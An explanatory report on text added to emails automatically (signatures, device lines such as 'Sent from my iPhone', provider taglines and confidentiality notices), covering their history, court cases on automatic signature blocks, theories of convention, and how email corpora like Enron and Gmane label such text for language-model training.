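# Email signatures, confidentiality notices and other automatically added text in messages drafted by language models

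## What text is added to emails automatically, and how does it get there?

Many emails end with text that the sender did not type. Phones add a line that names the phone, free mail services add an advertisement, companies add a legal notice, and newsletters close with instructions for leaving the list. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learned to write email partly from messages that contain such text. They can produce it themselves, in drafts that no phone or company server has touched. An invented message shows several of these pieces together:

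> Hi Tom,
>
> The contractor can start on Monday. Could you send me the floor plan before then?
>
> Regards,
> Anna
>
> Anna Keller
> Project Manager, Harrow & Pike Ltd
> 020 7946 0321
>
> Sent from my iPhone
>
> This email and any attachments are confidential and intended only for the addressee. If you have received this message in error, please notify the sender and delete it.

Anna typed the greeting, the two sentences and "Regards, Anna" this morning. She typed the three lines with her full name, job and number only once, last spring, in the settings of her phone's mail program, which has copied them into every message since. Apple supplied the line "Sent from my iPhone", which was already in the same settings field when she bought the phone, and she left it there when she added her details above it. The last paragraph came from a lawyer or a manager at Harrow & Pike. The company's mail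 server attached it after Anna pressed "send", so she did not see it in her draft and may not find it in her sent mail folder either.

The *sign-off* is the closing words that a sender types, such as "Regards, Anna". Everything below it is *appended text*, which a mail program, provider, list server or employer's server adds automatically. This includes the *personal signature*, a block of name, title and contact details that the sender usually wrote earlier but does not retype for each message. A *device line* is a default line that names the sending device. A *provider tagline* is an advertisement that a mail service adds to its users' messages, such as Yahoo's "Do you Yahoo!?". A *confidentiality notice* is a legal or privacy statement, usually from an employer's server, about who may read or use the message. An *unsubscribe footer* is the text at the end of a bulk email that explains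 how to stop such mail.

### Where the text enters the message

The mail program is the point of insertion closest to the sender and gives her the most control. It stores a template and pastes it into each new message. On a current iPhone, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the signature appears automatically at the bottom of every message, and the owner can edit it in the settings or set a different one for each account. Because the template is already in the draft when the writing window opens, she can also delete it from a single message.

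The BlackBerry, the pocket email device that many office workers carried before the iPhone, let its owner write a signature but did not show it while the owner was writing a message. Even text that senders had worded themselves could therefore go out without their seeing it in the message. According to Indiana University's *With a BlackBerry, how do I change my signature?*, the signature was added only when the message was sent, and it was a good idea for users to email themselves a test after editing it, because changes took a while to reach the server. BlackBerry's *Add a signature*, from the manual for an early model, also says that the signature is added after the message is sent.

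An employer's mail server adds text according to rules. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail system for organisations, an administrator writes a *mail flow rule*, which consists of a condition (such as the recipient being outside the company), an action (adding the text at the top or bottom of the message) and any exceptions. Microsoft's *Organization-wide message disclaimers, signatures, footers, or headers in Exchange Online* describes options beyond legal notices. The text may contain placeholders for the sender's name, title, department and phone number, which the server fills in, and the result can look exactly like a personal signature even though the sender never wrote one. The same kind of rule can add advertising, and one of Microsoft's examples puts a link to March specials at the top of all outgoing mail for a month.

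Unless the administrator restricts the rule, it applies to incoming mail as well as outgoing, so a company's notice can be added to messages written by people outside the company. Unless the administrator also adds an exception for messages that already contain the notice's wording, the server can add another copy with each reply, and a long thread may contain the same paragraph half a dozen times.

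The sender has little control over text that the mail server adds. According to Microsoft's *Create organization-wide signatures and disclaimers*, server-side signatures do not appear in the Sent Items folder, and the server cannot insert them directly under the latest reply. It also cannot skip a line whose placeholder has no value, so a rule with a "Fax:" line will presumably leave a bare label on mail from anyone without a fax number. On Domino, IBM's mail server, once an administrator switches notices on, every message from the server gets one, whatever its source, according to IBM's *Setting up and using message disclaimers*.

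Some arrangements fall in between. A BlackBerry manual for devices on an employer's server describes a "Remove Disclaimer" command, which the sender could choose while writing a message, but she could not change the notice's wording. In the company's later work app, the employer's control extends to the mail program itself. According to BlackBerry's *Manage your signatures*, the default signature is "Sent with BlackBerry Work", but a signature that the administrator specifies takes precedence, and the user cannot change it.

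A mail provider such as Hotmail or Yahoo can add text at the same stage for its own purposes. Jurvetson and Draper (1997), who had invested in Hotmail, wrote in *Viral Marketing phenomenon explained* that every outbound message carried the company's advertisement, and they called the advertisement's spread "involuntary". If the provider's server adds a tagline after the user clicks "send", she cannot delete it from the draft. The provider decides whether she can switch it off elsewhere.

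The fourth point at which text can be added is the mailing-list server. A mailing list is an address that forwards each message to all subscribers, and the server can add a footer on the way, typically with the list's name and an unsubscribe link. The list's administrator writes this footer, and the person who wrote the message first sees it when she receives her own copy as a subscriber. Newsletter services add unsubscribe footers in much the same way, but the sender is usually an organisation that set up the template itself.

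### From the Usenet signature to the corporate notice

Automatically added signatures are older than the web. Usenet, a network of discussion groups that began around 1980, had posting programs that read a file named .signature and added its contents to each post. Most people put their name and contact details in the file. According to Buttondown's *Email signatures and the power of defaults*, a short history from 2025, users also added poems and pictures made of typed characters. One set of guidelines suggested that four lines, or 300 characters, should be enough. A beginner's guide from 1992 warned that an advertisement in a signature would bring angry replies until the poster removed it.

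A line consisting of two hyphens and a space ("-- ") separated a post from its signature, and people kept using it in email. Gellens (2004) called it a "long-standing convention" in *RFC 3676*, one of the internet's numbered technical specifications. He mentioned it because RFC 3676 defines a text format in which a space at the end of a line means that the paragraph continues on the next line. The separator also ends in a space, so a program that applied the format literally would have joined the hyphens to the sender's name. Gellens therefore made the separator an exception, which mail programs must leave unchanged and must check for in incoming messages.

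RFC 3676 does not require anyone to use the separator, and the separator has never shown who wrote the text below it. Mailman, a program that runs many mailing lists, originally marked its footers with a row of underscores but later switched to the separator, two hyphens and a space. After that, programs could no longer use the separator alone to tell a list's footer from a subscriber's signature.

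Hotmail departed from the Usenet attitude to advertising by adding an advertisement to its users' emails. The free web-based email service launched on 4 July 1996, according to Microsoft (1999), which had since bought the company. Jurvetson and Draper write that Draper proposed adding the line "P.S. Get your free email at Hotmail" to every outgoing message. The proposal was contentious because users might balk at an automatic addition to their private messages. Hotmail compromised by setting the advertisement clearly apart from the message and dropping the "P.S."

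The dropped "P.S." matters because a postscript belongs to the letter-writer, so the advertisement would have read as Anna's own recommendation. Without those letters, a reader could see that the line came from the company. The investors Jurvetson and Draper still valued it for its "subtle implied endorsement by the sender", since the recipient learned that an acquaintance used the service and that it seemed to work.

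The exact wording of the tagline is uncertain. Jurvetson (2000), in *Turning Customers Into a Sales Force*, quoted a version that offered "Private, Free Email" and gave the site's address, while Buttondown repeats a story that Draper's first idea began "PS: I love you." Sources also disagree about the growth. The investors reported over 12 million subscribers in the first year and a half, and Buttondown gives 8.5 million for about the same period. Both numbers are large for a company that spent less than $500,000 on marketing, by its investors' count. It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the tagline, because free web-based email was also new. The best evidence that the tagline mattered is the investors' remark that "Free Email" buttons on busy websites brought in comparatively few people.

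Lines naming the sender's device came next. By January 2001, according to Buttondown, messages containing "Sent from my BlackBerry Wireless Handheld" had appeared in a report of the US Congress, and the line appeared again that December in emails about the collapse of Enron, an American energy company. It advertised the device, but also implied that the sender was busy and important, and perhaps excused typing errors.

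Accounts differ on whether every BlackBerry added its line by default. Indiana University told its users that the handheld added no signature until they switched the feature on. The Canadian Bar Association's *BlackBerry tips and tricks* described "Sent via BlackBerry" as a default that owners could change or delete with desktop software. Both may be right if the default varied by model or mail service.

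Apple began selling the iPhone at the end of June 2007. By 20 July, Edwards (2007), in *How To*, was explaining how to replace the default signature, "Sent from my iPhone", because other owners kept asking. MacRumors' *Change Sent from my iPhone email signature* still describes the line as the default in Apple's Mail app.

Confidentiality notices predate email. Fry (2013) reported in *The short history of email disclaimers* that lawyers had long put warnings at the top of paper documents and on fax cover sheets, but only when the contents called for it. In email, the warning often went on every message, and bankers, consultants and media companies began using it too. One investment research firm's notice ran to more than 2,500 words. Lawyers whom Fry interviewed doubted that most such notices bind anyone. But one of them, the general counsel of the law firm Skadden Arps, said a law firm still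 had a reason to use them, because when all other firms include a notice, leaving it out could look like a breach of a lawyer's duty to protect clients' confidences.

Regulation also encouraged automatic text. The US tax authority began to require a disclaimer on informal tax advice in about 2005, as recalled in Cades Schutte's *Here's Who Needs a Disclaimer at the End of Their Emails* (2022). Law firms then had to decide whether to program their email systems to add it only to tax specialists' messages or more widely. British company law requires businesses to include certain details about themselves in their emails, according to infolaw's *Email notices and email footers*, so some corporate footers are there to meet a legal requirement.

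### How a language model meets this text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. During training, an automatic procedure runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with only this training is a *base model*. Given Anna's message up to "Regards, Anna", it will continue with the kind of text that followed such words in its training data, which could be a phone number, a device line or a notice. Developers then apply *post-training*, which usually includes example answers and ratings of the model's own answers, to turn the base model into an assistant that responds to requests such as "write an email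 to my landlord".

The training text normally carries no record of who or what produced each line (such a record is called *provenance*). If Anna's email were in it, the model would get one run of characters from "Hi Tom" to "delete it", with no labels to distinguish what Anna typed this morning, what she typed last spring, Apple's words and her employer's. Her phone and the company's server had this information when they inserted their text, but it does not ordinarily travel with the email. A model might pick up on indirect clues, such as the "-- " line where a program used it, or the same paragraph appearing word for word under messages from thousands of different people.

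An assistant asked to write an email might end the draft with "Sent from my iPhone", even though no iPhone was involved. One explanation is that the model has learned a *convention*, a practice people follow because others do and expect them to, such as closing a letter with "Regards". The other is that it has reproduced *software residue*, text that appears in emails because a program added it, whether or not the sender intended it.

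When a language model ends an email with a signature, tagline or confidentiality notice, it could be following a human convention or copying text that software inserted. The history gives some support to each explanation, depending on the kind of text. Usenet posters wrote their own signatures and argued about the proper length, as people do with a convention. Hotmail's users did not write the tagline that the service added to their messages. The confidentiality notice is harder to classify. A law firm may adopt one because other firms have, but the employee sending the message doesn't decide whether to include it.

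## Do senders choose this text, and does it count as their words?

Anna knew about "Sent from my iPhone" and left it in place. Another owner may never have opened the settings, and a third may dislike the line but not know how to remove it. All three send the same words, so even an exact count of emails with a device line would not show how many senders had chosen it. There is better evidence about why people keep the line than about how many do.

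### An excuse that depends on the software

Phone owners may keep the default "Sent from my..." line mainly out of inertia, but some people want it. In The Dish's *Communicating With Caveats* (2013), a writer welcomed the line as a warning that the sender was typing on a tiny keyboard and might be abrupt or make mistakes. According to Electronic Design's *This post not sent from my smartphone*, Bianca Bosker, an editor at The Huffington Post, sometimes typed "Sent from my iPhone" at the end of emails she had written on her MacBook. She liked the suggestion that she was on the move and answering fast, which she thought excused typing errors and a lack of detail. Some of the status once attached to having a BlackBerry is also part of the appeal.

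Bosker chose the line deliberately, but her trick works only on readers who think a phone added it. If people commonly typed the line whenever they wanted an excuse, readers would take it about as seriously as "sorry, in a rush".

*Sent from My iPhone* (Carr and Stefaniak, 2012) tested whether a mobile signature excuses errors in an email. The experiment drew on *warranting theory*, which holds that people put more trust in a cue when the person it describes cannot easily manipulate it. A sender controls the grammar of an email, but the mail program normally supplies the mobile signature. The researchers asked 111 students to judge the credibility of the sender of an email about finding work after graduation, and varied whether the email contained errors and whether it ended with a mobile signature. Errors lowered the students' opinion of the sender, but less so when the email had a mobile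 signature.

In his 2012 master's thesis, *Attributions in Mobile Computer-Mediated Communication*, Morgan found no such softening. He recruited 239 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them an exchange between two colleagues who had never met. One colleague proposed a meeting in 161 words. Morgan wrote eight versions of the other's reply, which was either 7 or 37 words long, with or without misspellings, and with or without "Sent from my iPhone" at the end. The participants rated the man who had replied.

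The participants understood what the device line implied. When they rated how easy the man had found it to type, the average on a five-point scale was 3.38 without the line and 3.16 with it. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Morgan took account of the participants' own experience with smartphones. Misspellings made the man seem less intelligent and less conscientious, and the short reply made him seem less agreeable and less outgoing. The device line did not significantly reduce any of these effects.

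Morgan had more than twice as many participants as Carr. He calculated that his study had a 97% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so he could still have missed a small one. Morgan used plain typos such as "yuo", which readers may expect anyone to correct even on a phone, while Carr varied grammatical accuracy. Participants in both experiments judged a stranger, and the line might have a larger or smaller effect between people who know each other. A sender can't be sure that it will excuse a careless message.

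### When a program adds the name

Courts have had to decide the narrower question of whether a name that software put on an email can be the sender's signature. Some agreements bind people only if they are in writing and signed. Common examples are guarantees of another person's debt, sales of land and settlements of lawsuits. A party that makes such an agreement by email and later regrets it can argue that it never signed, because a program supplied the name.

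The English case of *Mehta v J Pereira Fernandes* (2006) arose from an unpaid bill for bedding. According to CMS's *Sign the bottom*, Nilesh Mehta, a director of the company that owed the money, had a member of his staff email the bedmaker's solicitors to offer his personal guarantee. The text of the email contained no name, but Mehta's email address appeared at the top, and the bedmaker argued that this was his signature.

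Judge Pelling disagreed. In the judgment, which Legal Guide's *Written Proof* reproduces, he compared the address to the name and number that a fax machine prints at the top of a page. In his view, a name is a signature only if someone put it in the document to authenticate it. He called the address "incidental" because an internet provider had inserted it after the email left the sender. He said that a typed name or initials would have been enough. Mehta's email also had no automatic footer, so Pelling did not have to decide whether one would count as a signature.

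A court in Manchester considered that question thirteen years later. Christine Rees owned a small plot on Windermere, and her neighbours, Mr and Mrs Neocleous, disputed her right of way to it across their land. Shortly before the tribunal hearing, their solicitors agreed by telephone that the neighbours would buy the plot for £175,000. Rees's solicitor, David Tear, set out the terms in an email, typed "Many thanks" and sent it. His firm's mail program added his name, his job title, the words "For and on behalf of AWB Charlesworth Solicitors" and his contact details. The other solicitor accepted by email, and the tribunal cancelled the hearing.

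Rees's side later asked the tribunal to relist the case, arguing that there was no binding sale because Tear had not signed. "I did not add my name at the bottom of the email," Tear said in a witness statement. In *Neocleous & Anor v Rees*, Pearce (2019) nevertheless held that Tear had signed.

Judge Pearce thought the word "automatic" could mislead. Microsoft Outlook had added the footer without any action by Tear that day, but only because someone had previously made a deliberate choice to enter the details and settings. Pearce found it hard to distinguish a name added under such a general rule from one the sender types every time. The recipient could not tell the two apart and had no reason to think Tear was unaware of the footer. Tear did know about it, and he seemed to be relying on it when he typed "Many thanks" with no name underneath. Pearce also observed that ordinary people now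 call such a footer a "signature", as Outlook does.

Pearce applied Pelling's test of intention and reached the opposite result on different facts. He argued that someone had once decided to insert the text and that the sender knew about it when he pressed "send", but one can be true without the other. Tear need not have made the decision himself, since the footer was his firm's policy. His own connection to the footer is that he knew it would be added and wrote his email accordingly.

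New York judges had long drawn the distinction that Pearce found so difficult, treating an email as signed if the lawyer typed her name at the end but not if her program filled it in. One court had upheld a settlement because the email ended "Thanks Brenda Greene", which suggested that its author had added her name on purpose.

The distinction was tested in the case of Erika Kendall, who was claiming on her employer's insurance after a collision. Her lawyer and the insurer's lawyer kept negotiating after an arbitration hearing, and on 19 September 2019 her lawyer confirmed by email that they had settled for $400,000. The email ended with "Sincerely", his name and his contact details. Neither lawyer knew that the arbitrator had awarded Kendall $975,000 three days earlier. When her lawyer received the award, he refused to go through with the settlement. The trial court sided with him, partly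 because nobody had shown that he had retyped his name.

Moulton (2021), in *Matter of Philadelphia Ins. Indem. Co. v Kendall*, reversed that decision for the appeal court and called the distinction between retyped and automatic names "a needless formality". In his view, a lawyer shows that he means to settle by sending the email, if the account is identifiably his own. This spares courts from hearing sworn arguments about who typed what. The sender can still dispute the email by showing that it came from a hacker or, as Moulton mentions in passing, from artificial intelligence. His rule makes the footer legally unnecessary, whereas Pearce's reasoning depended on it. The New York State Bar Association's *Hitting 'Send' May a Settlement Make* explains that the decision departed from another appellate department's approach and that New York's highest court had not ruled, so the matter was not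 settled for the whole state.

Texas courts have also disagreed. In *Cunningham v. Zurich* (2011), the court in Fort Worth held that a lawyer's signature block was not a signature. One reason, Texas Bar Blog's *Texas Courts of Appeals Differ on Email Signature Issue* (2017) reports, was that there was "nothing to show that the signature block was typed" by her. In *Khoury v. Tomlinson* (2017), a Houston court considered an email from Tomlinson, who had promised to repay a $400,000 investment. When sent a written summary of the promise, he replied that he agreed. He did not type his name in the reply, which ended with "sent from my iPhone", according to WSMT Law's *What Contract?*. The court nevertheless found his signature in the "from" field, where Pelling had refused to find Mehta's.

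In May 2026, a court in Austin, Texas, said that a lawyer's automatic email signature block could count as her signature. The opinion, published by FindLaw as *Jacqueline Morales, Appellant v. Evan Lowenberg, Appellee*, concerned a dispute between Morales, the lawyer, and her former partner over a stray dog they had taken in together. Morales emailed Lowenberg's lawyer an offer to give up the dog, and he accepted it about six hours later. Three days after that, her own lawyer tried to withdraw the offer. She argued that her signature block was more like a business card than a signature, but the court said it could be both.

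The Austin judges followed a 2025 Houston decision, *Thang v. Defy*, which had rejected the reasoning in *Cunningham*, partly because Texas had since amended the statute behind it. The *Thang* court saw no difference between typing a name in an email and creating a signature block to go with it: "They have signed it." The Austin judges also considered that Morales had put "Settlement Offer" in the subject line, set out terms and given a deadline, which was evidence of her intention apart from the block.

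All these cases are about names or addresses, which limits what they can show about other appended text. A signature authenticates the message above it. When Pearce found that Tear had signed, he found that Tear stood behind the terms of the sale, and he did not need to decide who had composed the footer. His reasoning also fits a device line poorly. Someone did once write "Sent from my iPhone" and set the rule that inserts it, but that person worked for Apple, and the line doesn't identify the sender. A confidentiality notice fits worse still if the server adds it out of the sender's sight, because she may not know that it is there. (Whether the notice binds the recipient is a separate question.)

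### Following a convention or leaving a setting alone

Text could still be a convention even if no sender endorses it as her own words. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a convention, and two of their accounts give different answers for email.

David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), began with coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on. For him, a convention is a regularity in what the members of a population do in a recurring situation. It has to meet these conditions:

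- Almost everyone conforms to it.
- Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
- People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Provided that almost everyone conforms, almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform too.
- There is an alternative regularity, such as driving on the other side, that people would have preferred to follow if almost everyone else had followed it.

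All of this must also be common knowledge in the population, so that people know it, know that others know it, and so on.

Ruth Millikan, in *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998), required much less of a convention. She defined conventions as patterns that people reproduce, and that spread partly through the weight of precedent rather than because they work better than the alternatives. People reproduce a pattern when they take its form from an earlier case, so that a different original would have led to a correspondingly different copy. Nobody has to expect others to follow the pattern, and it can be a convention even if most people ignore it.

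A device line that its owner has never touched fails Lewis's test, because she isn't responding to what she expects of other people. The line would stay in her settings even if nobody else had an iPhone. It meets half of Millikan's test, because every copy takes its form from Apple's template. If Apple had written "Sent from my pocket", millions of emails would have ended that way. But the phone makes the copies because of a setting. Precedent may have influenced Apple, which had the BlackBerry line as a possible model, but the owner did nothing that precedent could have influenced.

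Millikan's and Lewis's accounts treat Bosker's typed line differently. For Millikan it is a good example of a convention, since Bosker copied a familiar form and relied on its familiarity. Lewis allowed for conventions of signalling, in which senders use a signal in certain circumstances and readers respond accordingly. If honest senders keep the line so that readers will know they are on a phone, their practice might be such a convention. But Bosker was at her laptop, so on Lewis's account she was breaking the convention and benefiting because others kept it.

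For confidentiality notices, Lewis's account has to be applied to firms rather than employees. The Skadden lawyer's worry about being the only firm without a notice fits part of that account, because each firm has a reason to use one if it expects the others to. But Lewis also requires firms to prefer that any remaining firm use one too. A firm has no obvious reason to care whether a competitor's emails carry a notice, and it might be relieved if the whole profession stopped using them.

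Millikan's account avoids this difficulty, because lawyers carried the notice over from paper to email and other businesses copied it. Lawyers doubt that most notices bind anyone, so the notice probably spread more because of precedent than because it was useful, although some firms may have copied it because they believed it worked. Under either account, the employee does not follow the convention, because she neither copies the notice nor decides to conform.

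Millikan's definition looks easier to apply to a language model because it does not require expectations about other people. But it does require that the copying happen because of precedent, and an identical line at the end of a draft does not establish that. The phone reproduces Apple's template perfectly, yet it would be odd to say the phone is following a convention.

### Four degrees of choice

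The choice that a sender makes about this text can be strong, weak or absent, and four situations are worth keeping apart.

Senders type some of this text each time, such as "Regards, Anna", Brenda Greene's "Thanks" and Bosker's false device line. They choose the words and decide to include them in that message. Even courts that refused to accept an automatic signature block were prepared to accept a typed name.

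The sender sets up other text only once. Anna wrote her personal signature herself, but she made a single decision to add it to every later message, including ones she could not foresee. A signature that suits the working day may go out unchanged under an offer about a dog at 2:48 in the morning. Its presence in a given email is therefore weak evidence of what she was thinking when she wrote that email. Annotators of email collections have made a related distinction, labelling personal signatures separately from text that a mail program or mailing list added.

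A sender can also leave default text in place. A company wrote the words, but the sender could have removed them. How much choice that involves depends on the person. An owner who never opened the settings has not approved anything. Anna saw the device line and kept it, which is weak approval. Someone who keeps the line because it might excuse a typo is closer to having written it.

Finally, an employer can impose the text, deciding its wording and which messages get it, and the employee may be unable to refuse. This group includes both the confidentiality notice and Tear's footer, so lack of choice doesn't by itself stop text from counting as the sender's act. Tear knew that his name would appear and left room for it under "Many thanks", whereas Anna wrote nothing that depended on her employer's notice.

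## How much appended text do email corpora contain, and how is it labelled?

Most email is private, so researchers and developers have few large collections to study or train models on. Bevendorff, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2020), in *Crawling and Preprocessing Mailing Lists At Scale for Dialog Analysis*, list three main sources: public mailing lists and newsgroups, private email that people have volunteered or leaked, and the databases of companies and mail providers, which researchers can seldom share. The best-known collection comes from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and the largest public one comes from mailing lists, many of them about software. Both contain a good deal of appended text. Researchers have labelled it line by line, but their labels do not always separate text the sender wrote from text a program added.

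### The Enron emails

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission obtained Enron's email while investigating the company and made it public in 2003. According to *Enron Email Dataset*, the corpus's home page, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT later bought the data and found it damaged in places. Melinda Gervasio and others at SRI, a research institute, did most of the repairs. Their version leaves out attachments and some messages that former employees asked to have deleted.

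*Introducing the Enron Corpus* (Klimt and Yang, 2004) reports that the raw corpus contains 619,446 messages from 158 users. According to *CALO Enron Email Dataset*, eight of those users were duplicates with misspelled names, so the repaired version has 150.

Many of the messages are copies. Enron's mail software had created folders such as "all_documents", which held copies of emails in users' other folders. When Klimt and Yang removed these folders, 200,399 messages remained, about a third of the original number. One user's deleted items still included 1,124 nearly identical demands that Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, donate the proceeds of his stock sales. An email stored in two folders contributes its signature and legal notice twice, and repetition affects what a model learns.

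*Enron FERC email corpus in native PST* describes a fuller version, with 1,226,178 messages and 453,832 attachments. This version derives from a release by EDRM, a group that works on electronic evidence. Some copies of the EDRM release contain appended text that nobody at Enron saw. A message dated October 2001, reproduced by RARE Technologies, ends with a colleague's phone and fax numbers, a row of asterisks, and a notice that begins "EDRM Enron Email Data Set has been". Whoever prepared the data presumably added the notice years after the message was sent. A program that reads only the text could treat it as a footer from the original message.

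### Why "Sent from my iPhone" must come from elsewhere

*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) gives the date range of the Enron emails as 6 January 1998 to 4 February 2004. The later date is doubtful because the regulator had released the messages the year before, and a computer with a wrong clock may explain it. Either way, the emails predate the iPhone, which appeared in 2007, so a model cannot have learned "Sent from my iPhone" from them.

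Some Enron employees carried BlackBerries, and their messages ended with a default signature naming the device. For *The Enron Mobile Email Dataset*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2011) searched the corpus for this signature to find emails that people had written on the move. *A Versatile Dataset for Text Entry Evaluations Based on Genuine Mobile Emails* explains that they wanted these emails because researchers had been testing phone keyboards with invented phrases. After correcting errors and removing repeats, they had 2,239 sentences.

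Their method uses the device line to identify the device an email was written on. This works for the Enron emails because few people in 2001 had a reason to type the line by hand. It would have misclassified the emails that Bianca Bosker wrote on her laptop and ended with "Sent from my iPhone".

The corpus also contains provider taglines, because Enron's staff exchanged messages with people who used free mail services. Lampert, Dale and Paris (2009) labelled a sample of Enron emails for *Segmenting Email Message Text into Zones*, which gives "Do you Yahoo!?" as its example of advertising. Enron also had its own legal notice, which mentions Enron Corp., its affiliates and "the intended recipient". A model trained on this corpus could therefore learn a corporate notice, a webmail advertisement and the BlackBerry line, all in the wording of about 2001.

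The iPhone line must come from later text, and mailing-list archives are one likely source. Bevendorff's team print an exchange from April 2010 in which a fan thanks someone for the artwork on a music website. The fan's message closes with "kind regards" and a nickname, followed by "Sent from my iPhone". The same line appears again in the quoted text, left over from an older message.

Web pages are another possible source. In *Mining, analyzing, and modeling text written on mobile devices* (2019), Vertanen and Kristensson searched the web for text reliably traceable to some 300 kinds of mobile device, and found 341,000 sentences written on iPhones alone. Device lines are an obvious way to recognise such text, as they were in the Enron emails. Articles that explain how to remove the line must quote it, so a model's training data can include it where no phone inserted it.

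### Nine labels for the lines of an email

*Email zoning* means labelling each line of an email by its function. Early systems worked on Usenet posts, where lines quoted from an earlier message began with ">" and a search for that character found more than 95% of them. In the Enron emails, the same search found less than 10% of quoted lines. Microsoft Outlook, the most common program in the Enron sample, did not mark quotations that way, and its users did not put the old "-- " separator above their signatures.

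Lampert and colleagues randomly selected almost 400 messages from a version of the Enron corpus without duplicates. One of them assigned each non-blank line to one of nine zones, a task they found "relatively uncontroversial". In Anna's email from the beginning of this report, "Hi Tom" is a greeting, her two sentences are author text, "Regards, Anna" is a sign-off, her name, job title and phone number are a signature, and her employer's notice is a disclaimer. The other four zones are for advertising, automatic references to attachments, earlier messages quoted in replies, and forwarded messages.

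The table shows the number of lines in each zone, their share of all 7,922 lines, and how Lampert and colleagues grouped the zones for two purposes.

| Zone | Lines | Share | Group in the three-way scheme | Whose text in the two-way scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 2,415 | 30.5% | Sender | Sender's |
| Greeting | 85 | 1.1% | Sender | Sender's |
| Sign-off | 195 | 2.5% | Sender | Sender's |
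| Signature | 383 | 4.8% | Boilerplate | Sender's |
| Disclaimer | 97 | 1.2% | Boilerplate | Others' |
| Advertising | 83 | 1.0% | Boilerplate | Others' |
| Attachment | 26 | 0.3% | Boilerplate | Others' |
| Reply | 2,451 | 30.9% | Quoted | Others' |
| Forward | 2,187 | 27.6% | Quoted | Others' |

Signatures, disclaimers and advertising together make up 563 lines, or 7.1% of the sample. That figure understates the amount of appended text, because the scheme labels everything inside a quoted message as reply or forward, including any signature or notice. Excluding replies and forwards, the same 563 lines are 17% of the remaining lines. The real share in the whole sample is probably between those two figures, depending on how much appended text people left in when they quoted or forwarded a message.

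The two groupings classify signatures differently. The two-way scheme, meant for tasks such as working out who wrote an anonymous message, counts the signature as the sender's own text. The three-way scheme, meant for tasks such as finding requests in an email, counts it as boilerplate, meaning text that people reuse without changing it. About two thirds of the boilerplate lines in the sample are signatures, so the two-way scheme counts most of the three-way scheme's boilerplate as the sender's own text.

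The two schemes group signatures differently because the sender usually wrote her signature, but not at the same time as the message. Its wording is still evidence of who she is, but details such as her phone number don't help find a request in the message. Neither scheme counts disclaimers or advertising as the sender's text, which is consistent with the fact that an employee doesn't choose her company's notice.

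However, the annotator had only the text, so could not see who had composed a signature. David Tear's footer, which his law firm required, would have received the same label as the one Anna wrote herself. A device line is even harder to classify because it is inserted automatically, like a signature, but it also advertises a product and the sender did not write it. Under the two-way scheme, whether it counts as the sender's words depends on whether the annotator calls it a signature or an advertisement.

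### How well programs find the appended text

Lampert and colleagues used their labelled lines to train a program called Zebra, which assigns each line to one of the nine zones. It uses the line's length and position, the blank lines around it, its capitals, digits and web addresses, its words, and whether it contains the sender's name. Zebra labelled 87.01% of lines correctly, whereas labelling every line a reply would have been correct for 30.94%.

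Most of this success comes from the large zones. Zebra found 53% of the signature lines, 54% of the disclaimer lines and only 24% of the advertising lines. It mislabelled 170 of the 563 appended lines as author text, which accounts for most of its misses. Keeping only the lines Zebra labelled as author text would therefore have left a corpus in which about one line in fifteen was a signature, notice or advertisement. The researchers attribute the poor results on disclaimers and advertising to a shortage of examples. For signatures, which had more examples, they concluded that detection had become much harder since the days of Usenet.

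The 87% also depends on which emails and labels are used. In *Multilingual Email Zoning*, Jardim, Rei and Almeida (2021) collected results for several systems on another set of Enron emails, labelled by other researchers. Zebra scored only 25% on those emails, even with just two zones to choose from, while a newer system, Quagga, scored 98%. Differences in what the zones mean may explain part of the gap.

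Quagga's designers wanted to reconstruct conversations. HPI's *Email Structure* describes their training data, which includes Enron emails and messages from Apache Software Foundation mailing lists. Their more detailed scheme had five zones: body, header, greeting, sign-off and signature. None is for disclaimers or advertisements, so an annotator must put a confidentiality notice in one of the five. A high score with this scheme therefore does not show that a program can tell a notice from a signature.

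### 153 million mailing-list emails

Bevendorff and colleagues built the Webis Gmane corpus by downloading more than 153 million messages from 14,699 lists on Gmane, a service that has archived public mailing lists since 2002. The latest message is from May 2019, so the corpus includes nearly twelve years of email sent after the iPhone's release. Most of the lists are technical, and the Linux Kernel Mailing List accounts for 2.4 million messages.

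Their scheme has 15 labels, including several for computer code. It separates personal signatures from *MUA signatures*, a label that covers advertising and text added by the mail program (the "mail user agent") or the mailing list. Phones added both copies of "Sent from my iPhone" in the 2010 exchange, but only the one at the end of the new message received this label. The other was labelled as part of a quotation. The MUA label appears again below them, on a Yahoo! Groups footer with links for changing the subscription.

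This is the clearest attempt in any of these corpora to label text added by software separately. However, the scheme has no label for confidentiality notices. A notice that a server adds would seem to belong with the MUA signatures, but the annotator could hardly tell whether a notice came from a server or from the sender's mail program settings.

Annotators labelled 3,033 emails by hand, and the team trained a program called Chipmunk on them. Chipmunk considers each line together with the four lines above and below it. They then tested it on list mail and on 300 Enron emails. *Recall* is the share of lines in a category that the program finds:

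| | Mailing lists | Enron |
|---|---|---|
| All lines labelled correctly | 96% | 88% |
| Recall on MUA signatures | 91% | 65% |
| Recall on personal signatures | 77% | 85% |

Chipmunk was better at finding text produced by software than text written by people on mailing lists, but the reverse was true on Enron. This is probably because list footers and device lines repeat almost unchanged across thousands of emails, so Chipmunk could learn their wording. Enron's notices and taglines had different wording, whereas a name above a job title and a phone number looks much the same anywhere. If this is right, Chipmunk had learned to recognise particular pieces of software text more than general signs that software had produced them.

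Personal signatures and MUA signatures overlap in practice, even in a scheme that defines them separately. On list mail, Chipmunk labelled 6% of personal signature lines as MUA signatures and 7% as ordinary paragraphs. Bevendorff and colleagues note that personal signatures, MUA signatures and closings are "sometimes hard to discern even for humans".

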